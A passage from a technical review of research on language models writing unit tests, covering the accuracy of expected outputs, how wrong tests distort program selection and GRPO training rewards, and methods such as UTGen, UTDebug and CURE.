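| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Standard | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 83.8% | 77.5% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 88.2% | 79.9% |

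The best reasoning models did clearly better than the best standard ones. They also gained more from writing extra tests. DeepSeek-R1's score on HumanEval rose to 91.6%, while the two smaller models that the researchers tried leveled off at around 20 tests. (All these scores are for tests written without seeing a candidate program; showing the models one that might be faulty made their tests worse.)

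It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from reasoning, because the models differ in size, training and much else. The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model of the same size and family. The reasoning model identified the best program slightly more often but was worse at ranking all five. On MBPP, the correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.65, compared with 0.72 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

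Tests can also rank programs well without accurate expected outputs. If a test expects an output that none of the five programs returns, they all fail it and their order stays the same. Ficek and colleagues did use a measure that is more sensitive to wrong outputs: how far each program's share of passed tests was from its true share. On HumanEval, the average error was 0.18 for o3-mini and 0.21 for the best standard models, a much smaller gap than the rankings suggest.

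Even their prompt contains wrong expected outputs. It includes five sample tests for a function that finds the first repeated character in a string, and two of them expect the text "None" when no character repeats. The sample solution, which appears in another version of the prompt, would fail both tests because it returns Python's special value None, which is not equal to the text "None".

### The missing experiment

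We found no experiment that directly tests whether models write more accurate expected outputs when they derive them first, for tests written from a problem statement. Such an experiment would have one model write outputs for the same problems and inputs with and without a derivation, and compare how many were right. The pseudocode comparison by Han and colleagues comes close, but its baseline may have included other reasoning.

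Luo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in thinking switched on and off. When it wrote tests directly, 32.9% were valid without thinking and 30.5% with it. However, the valid tests written with thinking caught 33.7% of the wrong programs in the benchmark, compared with 23.7% for those written without it. Thinking may have led the model to choose harder inputs, which catch more wrong programs but are also more likely to produce a wrong output, break a rule or run out of time. Because the inputs differed, the comparison can't show whether thinking made the expected outputs more or less accurate.

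In 74% of its responses to the direct prompt in the same study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that solved the problem instead of writing tests. Many of its other responses were unusable because of format errors, such as code where the test data should have been. Luo and colleagues left the model out of their main results. They suspect that test writing is rare in training data and that training on long reasoning weakens a model's ability to follow instructions.

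Other researchers have varied the amount of reasoning but looked at different tasks or outcomes. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) compares four kinds of prompt, including one that tells the model to determine the expected outcome as part of a structured reasoning process. But the model starts from a finished test prefix and sometimes also sees the code under test. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses both step-by-step and direct prompts, but it measures how well the tests expose faults. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), all five reasoning models beat every other model at writing a test that takes a program along a chosen path, with o4-mini the best at 65.6%. That is evidence that reasoning helps models choose inputs, but it is not much evidence about whether reasoning helps them work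 out expected outputs.

### Evidence from 2026

The newest accuracy figures, from Liang and colleagues, cover two small open models. No figures turned up for the frontier models of 2026, and results for GPT-4 or GPT-4o are a poor guide to them. The closest evidence is in the previous section, where GPT-5.6 Sol predicted program outputs correctly 93% of the time on shorter inputs when it reasoned first. Such a model would probably also do well on small inputs given a clear problem statement instead of a program, but it would have to interpret the problem as well as carry out the steps.

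Research on newer models has focused on tests for existing software. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compares models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at different reasoning levels. The models see the code they are testing, so they can base expected outputs on what it does instead of working out what it should do. According to the paper, more reasoning does not guarantee a test suite that runs.

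*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) examines tests that Claude models wrote for real projects. In one project, Quay, 24 of 233 sampled tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 8 of 214 (3.7%) by Opus 4.6 and later models. The decline shows that the tests improved overall, but it does not measure how accurate their expected outputs were, because the flaws include weak assertions, bad setup and tests that do not check what they are meant to check.

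Results can be much worse for tests of changes to a whole codebase. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repositories in which 61.9% of model-written "repair tests" were defective and rejected the reference patch, a code change that the researchers took to be correct. These tests depend on the project's other files, settings and conventions, so they can fail for many reasons besides a wrong expected output. The figure is a reason for caution about using model-written tests on large codebases, but it cannot be compared with the percentages for self-contained problems.

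### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A model can raise its accuracy by copying an example input and output from the problem statement, but the resulting test, though correct, adds nothing. Li and Yuan deleted such examples for this reason. Liang and colleagues left up to three in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues' prompt includes the problem statement but asks for a new test. Deleting the examples also gave Li and Yuan's models less help with understanding the problem, since examples often clarify an unclear description.

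Choosing easy inputs has a similar effect. With the direct method, 37.9% of DeepSeek-V3's tests were valid, and they caught 17.0% of the wrong programs in Luo and colleagues' benchmark. In another method, the model wrote a program to generate inputs and a simple, slow program to compute the outputs. Only 28.2% of those tests were valid, but they caught 29.2% of the wrong programs. The less accurate method was more useful, at least after Luo and colleagues had used correct programs to remove the invalid tests.

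Published figures also mostly exclude problems with several right answers. Luo and colleagues removed them, and Liang and colleagues used only problems that require one exact output. This makes the grading fairer, but a model that writes tests for arbitrary problems will encounter such problems. A test that accepts only one of the right answers would still count as correct if the reference solution returned that answer.

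If the reference solution gives a wrong output, a test with the right output counts as an error, and a test with the same wrong output counts as correct. For some of their benchmarks, including Codeforces, Wang and colleagues used reference programs written by another model, QwQ-32B. Each program had passed all the tests that came with its problem, but a generated test may use an input that those tests didn't include.

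Even a program that works on every permitted input can produce misleading outputs, because it may also return something for inputs that the problem forbids. Liang and colleagues had two doctoral students review 300 inputs on which one accepted program returned an output but at least one other failed or gave a different output. Most of the inputs were automatic variations on earlier ones. From this sample, the researchers estimate that both reviewers would judge about 94% of such inputs invalid and about 4% valid. The reviewers also worked out the correct output for the 18 inputs that both called valid. It matched the first program's output in 13 cases and another accepted program's in one, and the other four cases were unclear. When accepted programs disagree, then, the input is usually invalid, but occasionally one of the programs is wrong.

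Accuracy per test can overstate how reliable a whole set of tests is. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports accuracy separately for inputs, outputs and complete suites, and counts a suite as valid only if all its outputs are correct. If each output independently has a 90% chance of being right, a set of ten will be entirely right only about 35% of the time. Liang and colleagues asked for at most three tests at a time. Half of Qwen3.5-9B's outputs on valid inputs were right, but only 5.1% of its responses on the 114 contest problems consisted entirely of tests that the accepted programs confirmed.

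## How do wrong expected outputs change the scores that programs receive?

The effect of wrong expected outputs depends on how test results are combined into a score. If a program must pass every test, one wrong expected output fails every correct program. If the score is the number of tests passed, a correct program can still get the highest score even when most of the tests are wrong. However, this depends on assumptions that often fail, especially when problems have yes-or-no answers or when the tests and programs contain the same mistakes.

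### Passing every test

Suppose that each test has the right expected output with probability a, independently of the others. A correct program passes the right tests and fails the wrong ones, so its chance of passing all m tests is a^m. In the previous section's example of ten tests at 90% accuracy, this is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so a correct program loses its all-or-nothing reward about two times in three. With 100 such tests, it would pass them all less than once in 37,000 times. For correct programs to pass all ten tests 90% of the time, each test would need to be 99% accurate.

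Adding tests to an all-or-nothing reward therefore catches more wrong programs but also rejects more correct ones.

Real errors are not spread so evenly, which raises the average share of correct programs that pass every test. If half the problems have perfect tests and the other half have tests that are 80% accurate, overall accuracy is still 90%, but correct programs pass all ten tests 55% of the time. All the failures are in the second half, where correct programs pass only 11% of the time. Those are probably the harder problems, from which a model in training has more to learn.

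When a problem has only one right output for each input, any program that passes a test with a wrong expected output must be wrong. If the reward requires passing every test, a single wrong expected output means that only wrong programs can earn it, if any do.

### Counting passes

Wang and colleagues worked out when best-of-N selection favors a correct program over a wrong one. Their answer depends on three probabilities:

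- p_u is the output accuracy, the chance that a test is correct.
- p01 is the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test.
- p00 is the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

The correct program gains a point on the wrong one when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability p_u(1 − p01). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program happens to return the same wrong output, which happens with probability (1 − p_u)p00. Otherwise both pass or both fail, and the gap stays the same. The average gain per test is

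μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

This is also the difference between the two programs' pass rates. If μ is positive, the correct program's lead tends to grow with every test, and its chance of winning approaches 1. If μ is negative, that chance approaches 0, so more tests make selection worse. (Wang and colleagues also turn μ into a training reward for test writers, which the next section covers.)

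Wrong tests do limited harm to this score because most of them fail every program. In the earlier list-cutting problem, an expected output of 9 matches a plausible mistake, but an expected output of 13 probably helps no program.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured p01 at 36.5% and p00 at 9.1% for tests from a model with 14 billion parameters that they had trained. Setting μ to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

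p_u = p00 / (1 − p01 + p00) = 0.091 / 0.726 ≈ 0.125

Selection by pass count could then work with almost seven out of eight tests wrong. With a simpler training reward based only on accuracy, the two rates were 42.2% and 14.7%, which raises the break-even point to 20%. In *B4*, Chen measured rates of about 40% and 10% for CodeGen, an older code model, on HumanEval, which give a break-even point of 14%.

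These thresholds hold p01 and p00 fixed while accuracy changes, which is a simplification. A weaker test writer may also make more of the natural mistakes that wrong programs make, which would raise p00.

### How many tests it takes

Even when μ is positive, a wrong program can win by luck if there are few tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent values strays from its average, gives a bound on this:

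chance that the correct program fails to win ≤ exp(−mμ²/2)

Wang and colleagues give a looser version, with 8 in place of 2, because their proof uses a wider range than necessary for each test's contribution. Their version is still true, but it requires four times as many tests.

With the measured rates, an output accuracy of 40% gives μ = 0.4 × 0.635 − 0.6 × 0.091 = 0.20, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.49. Under the bound, 151 tests at 40% accuracy or 25 at 80% are enough to guarantee that the correct program wins 95% of the time. The looser version of the bound gives about 600 tests at 40% and 100 at 80%.

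Both versions of the bound overestimate how many tests are needed to compare two programs. Calculating the probability directly, under the same assumptions, gives about 23 and 6 tests. But real selection involves more than two programs. If the correct program has to beat 15 wrong ones, the bound rises to 287 and 48 tests.

On these numbers, generating more tests seems to substitute for generating better ones while using fewer tokens. If a directly written test takes 50 tokens, 151 of them take about 7,500. Qwen3-4B averaged 2,419 tokens per derived test on MBPP, so 25 derived tests would take about 60,000. Even if derivation raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, choosing between two programs this way would still take more tokens. The case for working out the output first is stronger when extra tests cannot make up for low accuracy.

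### Yes-or-no problems

One such case is a problem with only two possible outputs. If a test's expected output is wrong, any program that gives a wrong output on that input passes the test, because only one wrong output is possible.

Let e be the share of test inputs on which the wrong program errs, and suppose that it is the same for correct and wrong tests. Then p01 is 1 − e and p00 is e, so

μ = p_u × e − (1 − p_u) × e = e(2p_u − 1)

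This is positive only if accuracy exceeds 50%. The table compares the two cases, with p01 at 36.5% in both. It shows how many tests guarantee a 95% chance of beating one wrong program.

| Output accuracy | μ, measured rates | Tests needed | μ, yes-or-no problem | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 2,040 | −0.38 | more tests hurt |
| 40% | 0.20 | 151 | −0.13 | more tests hurt |
| 60% | 0.34 | 51 | 0.13 | 372 |
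| 80% | 0.49 | 25 | 0.38 | 42 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 15 | 0.64 | 15 |

Most problems fall between these extremes. When a test's expected output is wrong and a program also gets that input wrong, the two wrong outputs match with some probability q. The break-even accuracy is then q / (1 + q). For a yes-or-no problem, q is 1. With three possible outputs, and errors split evenly between the two wrong ones, q is one half and the break-even accuracy is one third. The rates Wang and colleagues measured correspond to a q of about one seventh.

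The 50% threshold is optimistic, because test writers and programs tend to fail on the same tricky inputs. In the leap-year example, a model is most likely to write the wrong output for 1900, the input on which program A also fails. If a wrong program errs twice as often on the inputs of wrong tests as on those of correct tests, the threshold rises to 67%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, give a real example in which the problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of programs was correct and passed 218 of the generated tests. Another group wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226. The answer is always yes or no, so when the two groups gave different answers on a test, exactly one of them passed. Because the incorrect group passed more tests, more of the tests on which they differed had a wrong expected output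 than a right one. Counting passes would therefore have selected a wrong program.

### A condition that assumes the worst

Xu and colleagues analyze pass counts with two quantities. The soundness error, α, is the chance that a test's expected output is wrong. The counterexample rate, δ, is the chance that a test is correct and a given wrong program fails it. If a problem has several wrong programs, δ is the lowest of their rates.

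They require δ to be greater than α, which in the earlier notation means that p_u(1 − p01) must exceed 1 − p_u. Unlike μ, this condition leaves out p00, which amounts to assuming that the wrong program passes every wrong test. With p01 at 36.5%, accuracy must then exceed 61%, whereas with the measured p00 it only has to exceed 12.5%.

If the condition holds, the chance of selecting a wrong program from N candidates with K tests is at most

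(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

At 80% accuracy, δ is 0.51 and α is 0.20. It then takes 64 tests to guarantee a correct program a 95% chance of outscoring one wrong program, and 121 tests to guarantee the same chance against 15. At 40% accuracy, the bound gives no guarantee, although pass counts may still work.

Taking the hardest program to catch makes the condition much more demanding. If only one correct test in ten reveals a program's bug, accuracy must exceed 91%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using the worst case is conservative, and they also give a sharper bound with a separate rate for each wrong program. But their condition doesn't require an estimate of how often wrong tests and wrong programs agree, which is hard to get for a new problem.

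### A hundred tests per problem

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* examined the effect of adding tests in practice. For each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more thorough official tests, the researchers generated 200 programs with one model and 100 unit tests with another. They then measured selection with different numbers of programs and tests. Each of their unit tests can contain several test cases, and a program passes the unit test only if it passes them all.

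More tests improved selection for every pair of models. More tests from GPT-4o raised the success rate by 11 percentage points for programs from Llama3-8B and by 5 points for programs from the stronger Llama3-70B. Hard problems benefited most. A single test from Gemma-2-27B was much less useful than one from Llama3.1-70B, but 100 tests from either model were about equally useful.

Sampling more programs did not always improve selection. In one combination, selection got worse, and the researchers suggest that some of the extra programs were wrong but passed the tests. Chen proves a more general result in *B4*. If the tests stay the same while the number of wrong programs grows, the accuracy of selection by pass count falls toward zero, because one of the wrong programs will eventually pass enough tests by luck.

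The study also measured how often the tests misjudged programs, using either a single test or 100 combined. CodeRM-8B is a small model the researchers trained to write tests.

| Test writer | Correct programs rejected, one test | Correct programs rejected, 100 tests | Wrong programs accepted, one test | Wrong programs accepted, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.1% | 30.6% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
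| Llama3.1-70B | 34.5% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| CodeRM-8B | 38.6% | 22.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% |

A single test by Llama3.1-70B accepted about 65% of correct programs and 11% of wrong ones, so μ was about 0.54 on average. If the tests were independent and every problem were like the average one, the formulas predict that a given wrong program would score at least as high as a correct one on 100 tests less than once in a million times. In practice, the combined tests still rejected 26% of correct programs, and they accepted a larger share of wrong programs than a single test did.

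Some of the remaining errors probably come from bugs that few tests reveal. But the large number of correct programs rejected suggests that wrong tests were concentrated on certain problems, where generating more tests did not help.

Xu and colleagues also found small gains from extra tests. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% of LiveCodeBench problems on a single try. Choosing among 32 programs with one test per program raised this to 48.8%, and quadrupling the number of tests raised it only to 50.5%. Part of the reason is that no number of tests can help when all 32 programs are wrong.

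### When tests and programs share a mistake

The formulas assume that errors in different tests are independent. This is reasonable for arithmetic slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, but not when a model misreads the problem, because the same misreading can appear in many tests and many programs.

Suppose a model misreads a problem 60% of the time, and consider only inputs for which the two readings give different outputs. A program based on the misreading passes every test based on the misreading and fails all the others. For this program, p_u is 0.4, p01 is 0 and p00 is 1, so μ is −0.2. After 100 tests, the wrong program has passed about 20 more tests than the correct one.

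Averaging μ over many problems can hide the ones where it is negative. If μ is 0.3 on nine problems out of ten and −0.2 on the tenth, the average is 0.25. With enough tests, selection will be right on the nine and wrong on the tenth, so its accuracy levels off at 90%. In Chen's measurements on HumanEval in *B4*, p00 was close to zero for most problems, but p01 was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

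Misreadings were common in *CodeT*'s results. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, one of the smaller models wrote a correct program but the system ranked a different group first. Chen and colleagues examined these cases by hand. They attributed 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. One problem is to sort a list in an order that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means adding two numbers, but the top-ranked programs added up the whole list.

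Showing a model the code before it writes the tests can make the tests more likely to share the code's errors. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that faults in generated code often reappeared in tests written afterwards. Those tests detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently, because the code and the tests were wrong in the same way.

Asking a model to check its own tests may not remove the wrong ones. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged official test cases correctly up to 90% of the time. But when models judged tests they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong tests.

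If the description really is ambiguous, even a perfect reader cannot know which output the author wanted. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*. When models revise their programs after seeing the results of running them, an ambiguous task description leaves an error that more feedback cannot remove.

### Scoring agreement as well as passes

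CodeT was an early attempt to make selection less dependent on correct tests. Chen and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI code model, to sample 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The test prompt ended with the start of an assertion, so Codex wrote the expected outputs directly. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which still uses CodeT as a baseline, also asks for assertions only and discourages explanations.

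CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. The group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. Group size counts because correct programs should all behave alike, while wrong ones are usually wrong in different ways. In the threshold example, the correct group had 61 programs and passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. The wrong group passed more tests but had only 30 programs, so it scored 6,780.

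With the strongest Codex model, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. It reached 56.5% with only ten tests per problem. A simpler method ran the programs on the generated inputs and chose the largest group with matching outputs. This method reached 55.1% without using the expected outputs, so the inputs alone accounted for a good part of the improvement.

Test quality still mattered. CodeGen solved 36.7% of the problems when CodeT used CodeGen's own tests and 47.7% with tests from the strongest Codex model. Chen and colleagues call a wrong test "toxic" if at least one of the generated programs passes it, since a wrong test that they all fail cannot change the programs' ranking. Models that wrote less accurate tests also wrote more toxic ones.

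CodeT gives higher scores to larger groups of programs that agree, so wrong programs can score well if many of them share a misreading. Chen proves in *B4* that adding programs makes CodeT more reliable if a large enough share of them are correct, and less reliable if too few are. Scoring programs by the number of tests they pass depends more on having enough correct tests.

*B4* came before Wang and colleagues' paper and uses nearly the same probability model. For each group, it estimates how well the passes and failures would fit if that group were correct. It assumes in advance that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. The table shows the share of problems for which each method chose a correct program, excluding problems where the programs were all right or all wrong.

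| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| APPS contest problems, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

Choosing programs by how many tests they passed did worse than choosing at random for CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval. CodeGen's average rates would make μ positive, so they predict this result poorly. With 100 programs per problem, wrong programs also had many chances to outscore correct ones.

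A more exact calculation alone is unlikely to improve selection much further. B4 uses an approximation that assumes the programs in a group are either all correct or all wrong. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, replaced it with an exact calculation of each program's chance of being correct. With B4's standard settings, this did not change the choice in any of 2,421 comparisons, or in another 4,035 on data from a different source. If the selected program is wrong, the tests or the assumptions are more likely to be the cause than the approximation.

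### One wrong test in a training update

In reinforcement learning, a wrong test can change which programs a model learns to write. For example, suppose a GRPO group has eight programs and five tests, and the fifth test may have a wrong expected output. Two of the programs are correct. A third, the near miss, passes the first four tests but returns a wrong output on the fifth input. The other five pass three, two, two, one and one of the first four tests, and fail the fifth whether or not its expected output is right.

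The table gives each program's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write programs with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

| Fifth test | Reward | Two correct programs | Near miss | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | All-or-nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Right output | Pass rate | +1.38 | +0.73 | +0.08 to −1.22 |
| Wrong output that no program returns | All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
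| Wrong output that no program returns | Pass rate | +1.13 | +1.13 | +0.31 to −1.33 |
| Wrong output that the near miss returns | All-or-nothing | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong output that the near miss returns | Pass rate | +0.90 | +1.62 | +0.18 to −1.26 |

If no program returns the wrong output that the fifth test expects, every program fails that test and the all-or-nothing reward is zero for the whole group. The model learns nothing from the problem, even though a quarter of its programs were correct. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the model's parameters may still change, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. But that penalty contains no information about which programs were correct.

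*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a way to learn from groups in which every program fails. It gives each correct program a fixed +1 and each incorrect one a fixed −1, instead of comparing programs with the group average. This makes sense if the programs are wrong, but if a wrong test caused the failures, correct programs would also receive −1 and the update would discourage them.

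If the near miss returns the wrong expected output, it is the only program that passes all five tests. The all-or-nothing reward then strongly reinforces it and makes the correct programs less likely. If the same model keeps writing the tests, this training can make it more likely to repeat the error in later tests. *TRUER* (2026) describes a similar process for rewards based on a majority vote. If 18 of 32 answers share the same mistake and 10 are correct, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.88 and the correct ones −1.13. After the update, the wrong answer is more likely to win the next vote.

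A wrong test does less harm under a pass-rate reward. The correct programs get a positive advantage in all three situations and always score higher than the five weaker programs. However, the wrong test removes their lead over the near miss. If the near miss happens to match the wrong output, it scores higher than the correct programs under this reward too.

Pass rates also cause a problem when every test is right, since the near miss still gets +0.73. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this as a general problem with partial credit in GRPO, which reinforces a failed attempt whenever it scores above the group average. This is common early in training, when most attempts fail. A near miss may be worth reinforcing if it needs only a small correction, but a high pass rate does not guarantee that. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort failed programs into those helpful to learn from and those harmful,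 for example because they used a different core algorithm or were too slow. In 116 of 318 tasks, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.

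## Can models be trained to write tests that are both correct and revealing?

Training can make model-written tests more accurate and better at exposing bugs, but improving one often worsens the other. The inputs most likely to break a program tend to have outputs that are the hardest to work out, while easy inputs tend to miss bugs.

### Asking for a revealing test

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 170 faulty programs for MBPP problems. Each program passed between 50% and 95% of the official tests, so its bug was fairly subtle. The researchers asked models for either an ordinary test or one that the program would fail, then used a reference solution to check whether the input revealed the bug and whether the expected output was right.

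For example, one function in the paper should return the next palindrome after a given number, but the faulty version works only for multiples of 10. The tests 120 → 121 and 123 → 131 are both correct, but only the second reveals the bug.

| Model | Request | Input reveals the bug | Output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Ordinary test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Revealing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
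| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Ordinary test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Revealing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | Revealing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model for revealing tests, it found many more revealing inputs but got many more outputs wrong. The share of tests that were both correct and revealing hardly changed.

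The larger models did not show the same trade-off here, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly. But on a larger set of 325 programs that included more obvious bugs, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 35.6%.

Prasad and colleagues argue that revealing inputs are often edge cases, whose outputs are harder to predict. Their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because accuracy also fell on inputs that missed the bug. In the smaller model's ordinary tests, the output was right for about 52% of the inputs that revealed the bug and 59% of those that did not. When the model tried to reveal the bug, these figures fell to 37% and 43%. Some of the inputs that missed the bug may have been failed attempts at edge cases, with outputs that were just as hard to work out. The faulty program in the prompt may also have misled the model, as Ficek and colleagues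 found in their experiments.

The model's accuracy fell to 40.8% even though it was already working out the expected outputs first. The prompt for revealing tests told it to suggest a cause for the bug, reason about an input, and then reason step by step about what a correct program would return.

The paper is inconsistent about the prompt for ordinary tests. According to its text, the model saw only the problem description and wrote the input and output together, but the printed prompt includes the faulty program and asks only for an input. Some of the difference between the two types of test may therefore come from the different prompts.

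### Training on explained answers

To improve both halves of the test, Prasad and colleagues developed a training method called UTGen. They started with about 48,000 coding problems that had reference solutions and made training examples in four steps:

1. The model they wanted to train wrote two faulty versions of each reference solution, with mistakes that a programming student might make.
2. For each faulty version, the model had five attempts to find an input on which it returned something different from the reference solution.
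3. The researchers ran the reference solution on that input and used the result as the expected output.
4. The model saw the input and this output, and explained step by step how one led to the other. The researchers placed the explanation before the output in the training example.

This gave about 30,000 examples for each smaller model and nearly 70,000 for the largest. The researchers then trained each model to imitate its examples.

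The model already had the answer when it wrote the explanations, so they are not real derivations. An explanation can contain a mistake and still end with the right output. After training, the model has to write the explanation before it has the output, so the explanation then serves as a derivation.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's output accuracy to 58.0%, about the same as for ordinary tests, and 42.0% of its inputs revealed the bug. The share of tests that were both correct and revealing rose from 14.7% to 20.2%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 29.4% to 34.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's. The researchers did not train a version without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

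If a bug is obvious, there is less reason to look for revealing inputs. On 158 HumanEval programs that failed every official test, 86.5% of the smaller model's ordinary tests were both correct and revealing. After UTGen training, the share fell to 72.5% because the model got more of the expected outputs wrong.

### Working out each output eight times

Prasad and colleagues also built UTDebug, a system that uses generated tests to fix faulty programs. It generates three tests, shows the model one that the program fails, and prompts the model to fix the program. It keeps the fix only if the new program passes more of the tests. If a program passes all three, UTDebug treats it as correct and stops.

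After three rounds on the 170 subtle bugs, the 7-billion-parameter model fixed 29.4% of the programs with UTGen tests, 17.1% with ordinary tests and 16.5% with no tests. The 32-billion-parameter model fixed fewer programs with ordinary tests (22.9%) than with no tests (32.9%), probably because tests that miss a bug can end debugging too early.

UTDebug does not rely on a single derivation. The model works out each expected output eight times, and the system uses the most common answer. If no answer gets at least half of the votes, the system discards the test. The researchers measured how much this voting helped the 7-billion-parameter model on the larger set of 325 programs:

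| Tests | Fixed with voting | Fixed without voting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| UTGen | 37.5% | 26.2% |

Without voting, UTGen's tests were less useful than ordinary ones. The harm from wrong outputs seems to have outweighed the benefit of the revealing inputs. Voting added 11.4 points for UTGen's tests and 4.0 for ordinary ones, perhaps because the outputs of UTGen's tests were harder to work out.

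Voting can correct occasional slips, but not a misreading that recurs in most attempts. It also takes eight times as much computation to derive the outputs. The experiment measured how many programs the model fixed, not how many outputs were right, so it doesn't show how much voting improved accuracy.

### Rewarding a test by which programs fail it

UTGen trains models to imitate examples. In CURE, Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, so they don't need examples of good tests. For each problem, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the researchers run every program on every test. They also run the programs on trusted tests that come with the problem, and count a program as correct if it passes all of them.

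Each generated test then earns a reward based on the results:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

(The printed formula multiplies over all the programs, so a single wrong one would prevent any positive reward. The paper's explanation makes clear that the product should cover only the correct ones.)

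With the three leap-year programs from earlier, the rewards would be as follows:

| Test case | Correct program | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 → True | pass | A and B | 0 |
| 1900 → False | pass | B | +1 |
| 2000 → True | pass | A | +1 |
| 1900 → True (wrong) | fail | A | −1 |
| 2024 → False (wrong) | fail | none | 0 |

The reward is an estimate of μ, the average lead a test gives correct programs over wrong ones, so a test that leaves the ranking unchanged gets a reward of 0.

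A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass and 0 to all others. Then 2024 → True would earn as much as 1900 → False, so a model could get the full reward by always choosing easy inputs. The two wrong tests would also score the same, although only 1900 → True helps a faulty program.

Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each reward for 100 steps. With the full reward, wrong programs passed 36.5% of the correct tests instead of 42.2%, and 9.1% of the wrong tests instead of 14.7%.

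CURE does not need reference solutions, but it does need thorough trusted tests. If the trusted tests for the leap-year problem did not include the year 2000, program B would count as correct. The test 2000 → True would then earn −1, even though it is a good test, because B fails it and A passes it. CURE also needs at least one correct program in the group. Without one, the results don't show whether a generated test's expected output is right.

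The researchers trained on 4,500 fairly easy contest problems. Output accuracy rose on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 35.8% → 79.4% | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.5% → 83.3% |
| LiveBench | 26.5% → 54.8% | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.8% → 84.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6% → 57.7% | 35.7% → 81.4% | 50.9% → 86.8% |
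| CodeContests | 26.7% → 62.6% | 43.8% → 86.0% | 43.6% → 72.2% |
| Codeforces | 18.9% → 45.6% | 20.7% → 82.3% | 54.1% → 65.8% |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the other two models, yet its accuracy on LiveBench more than doubled. It seems unlikely that so little training taught it that much about computing outputs, so it may also have learned the required layout of the tests. For this model, the researchers adjusted the reward to favor shorter responses, which became about 35% shorter on average. Accuracy still rose, so much of the original reasoning was apparently unnecessary.

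### Whether the inputs became easier

The models choose their own inputs, so accuracy can rise because they get better at working out outputs or because they learn to pick easier inputs. The prompt already favors easy inputs, and the reward does too. A test with a wrong output gets no reward at best, so the safest choice is the easiest input that still catches some wrong programs.

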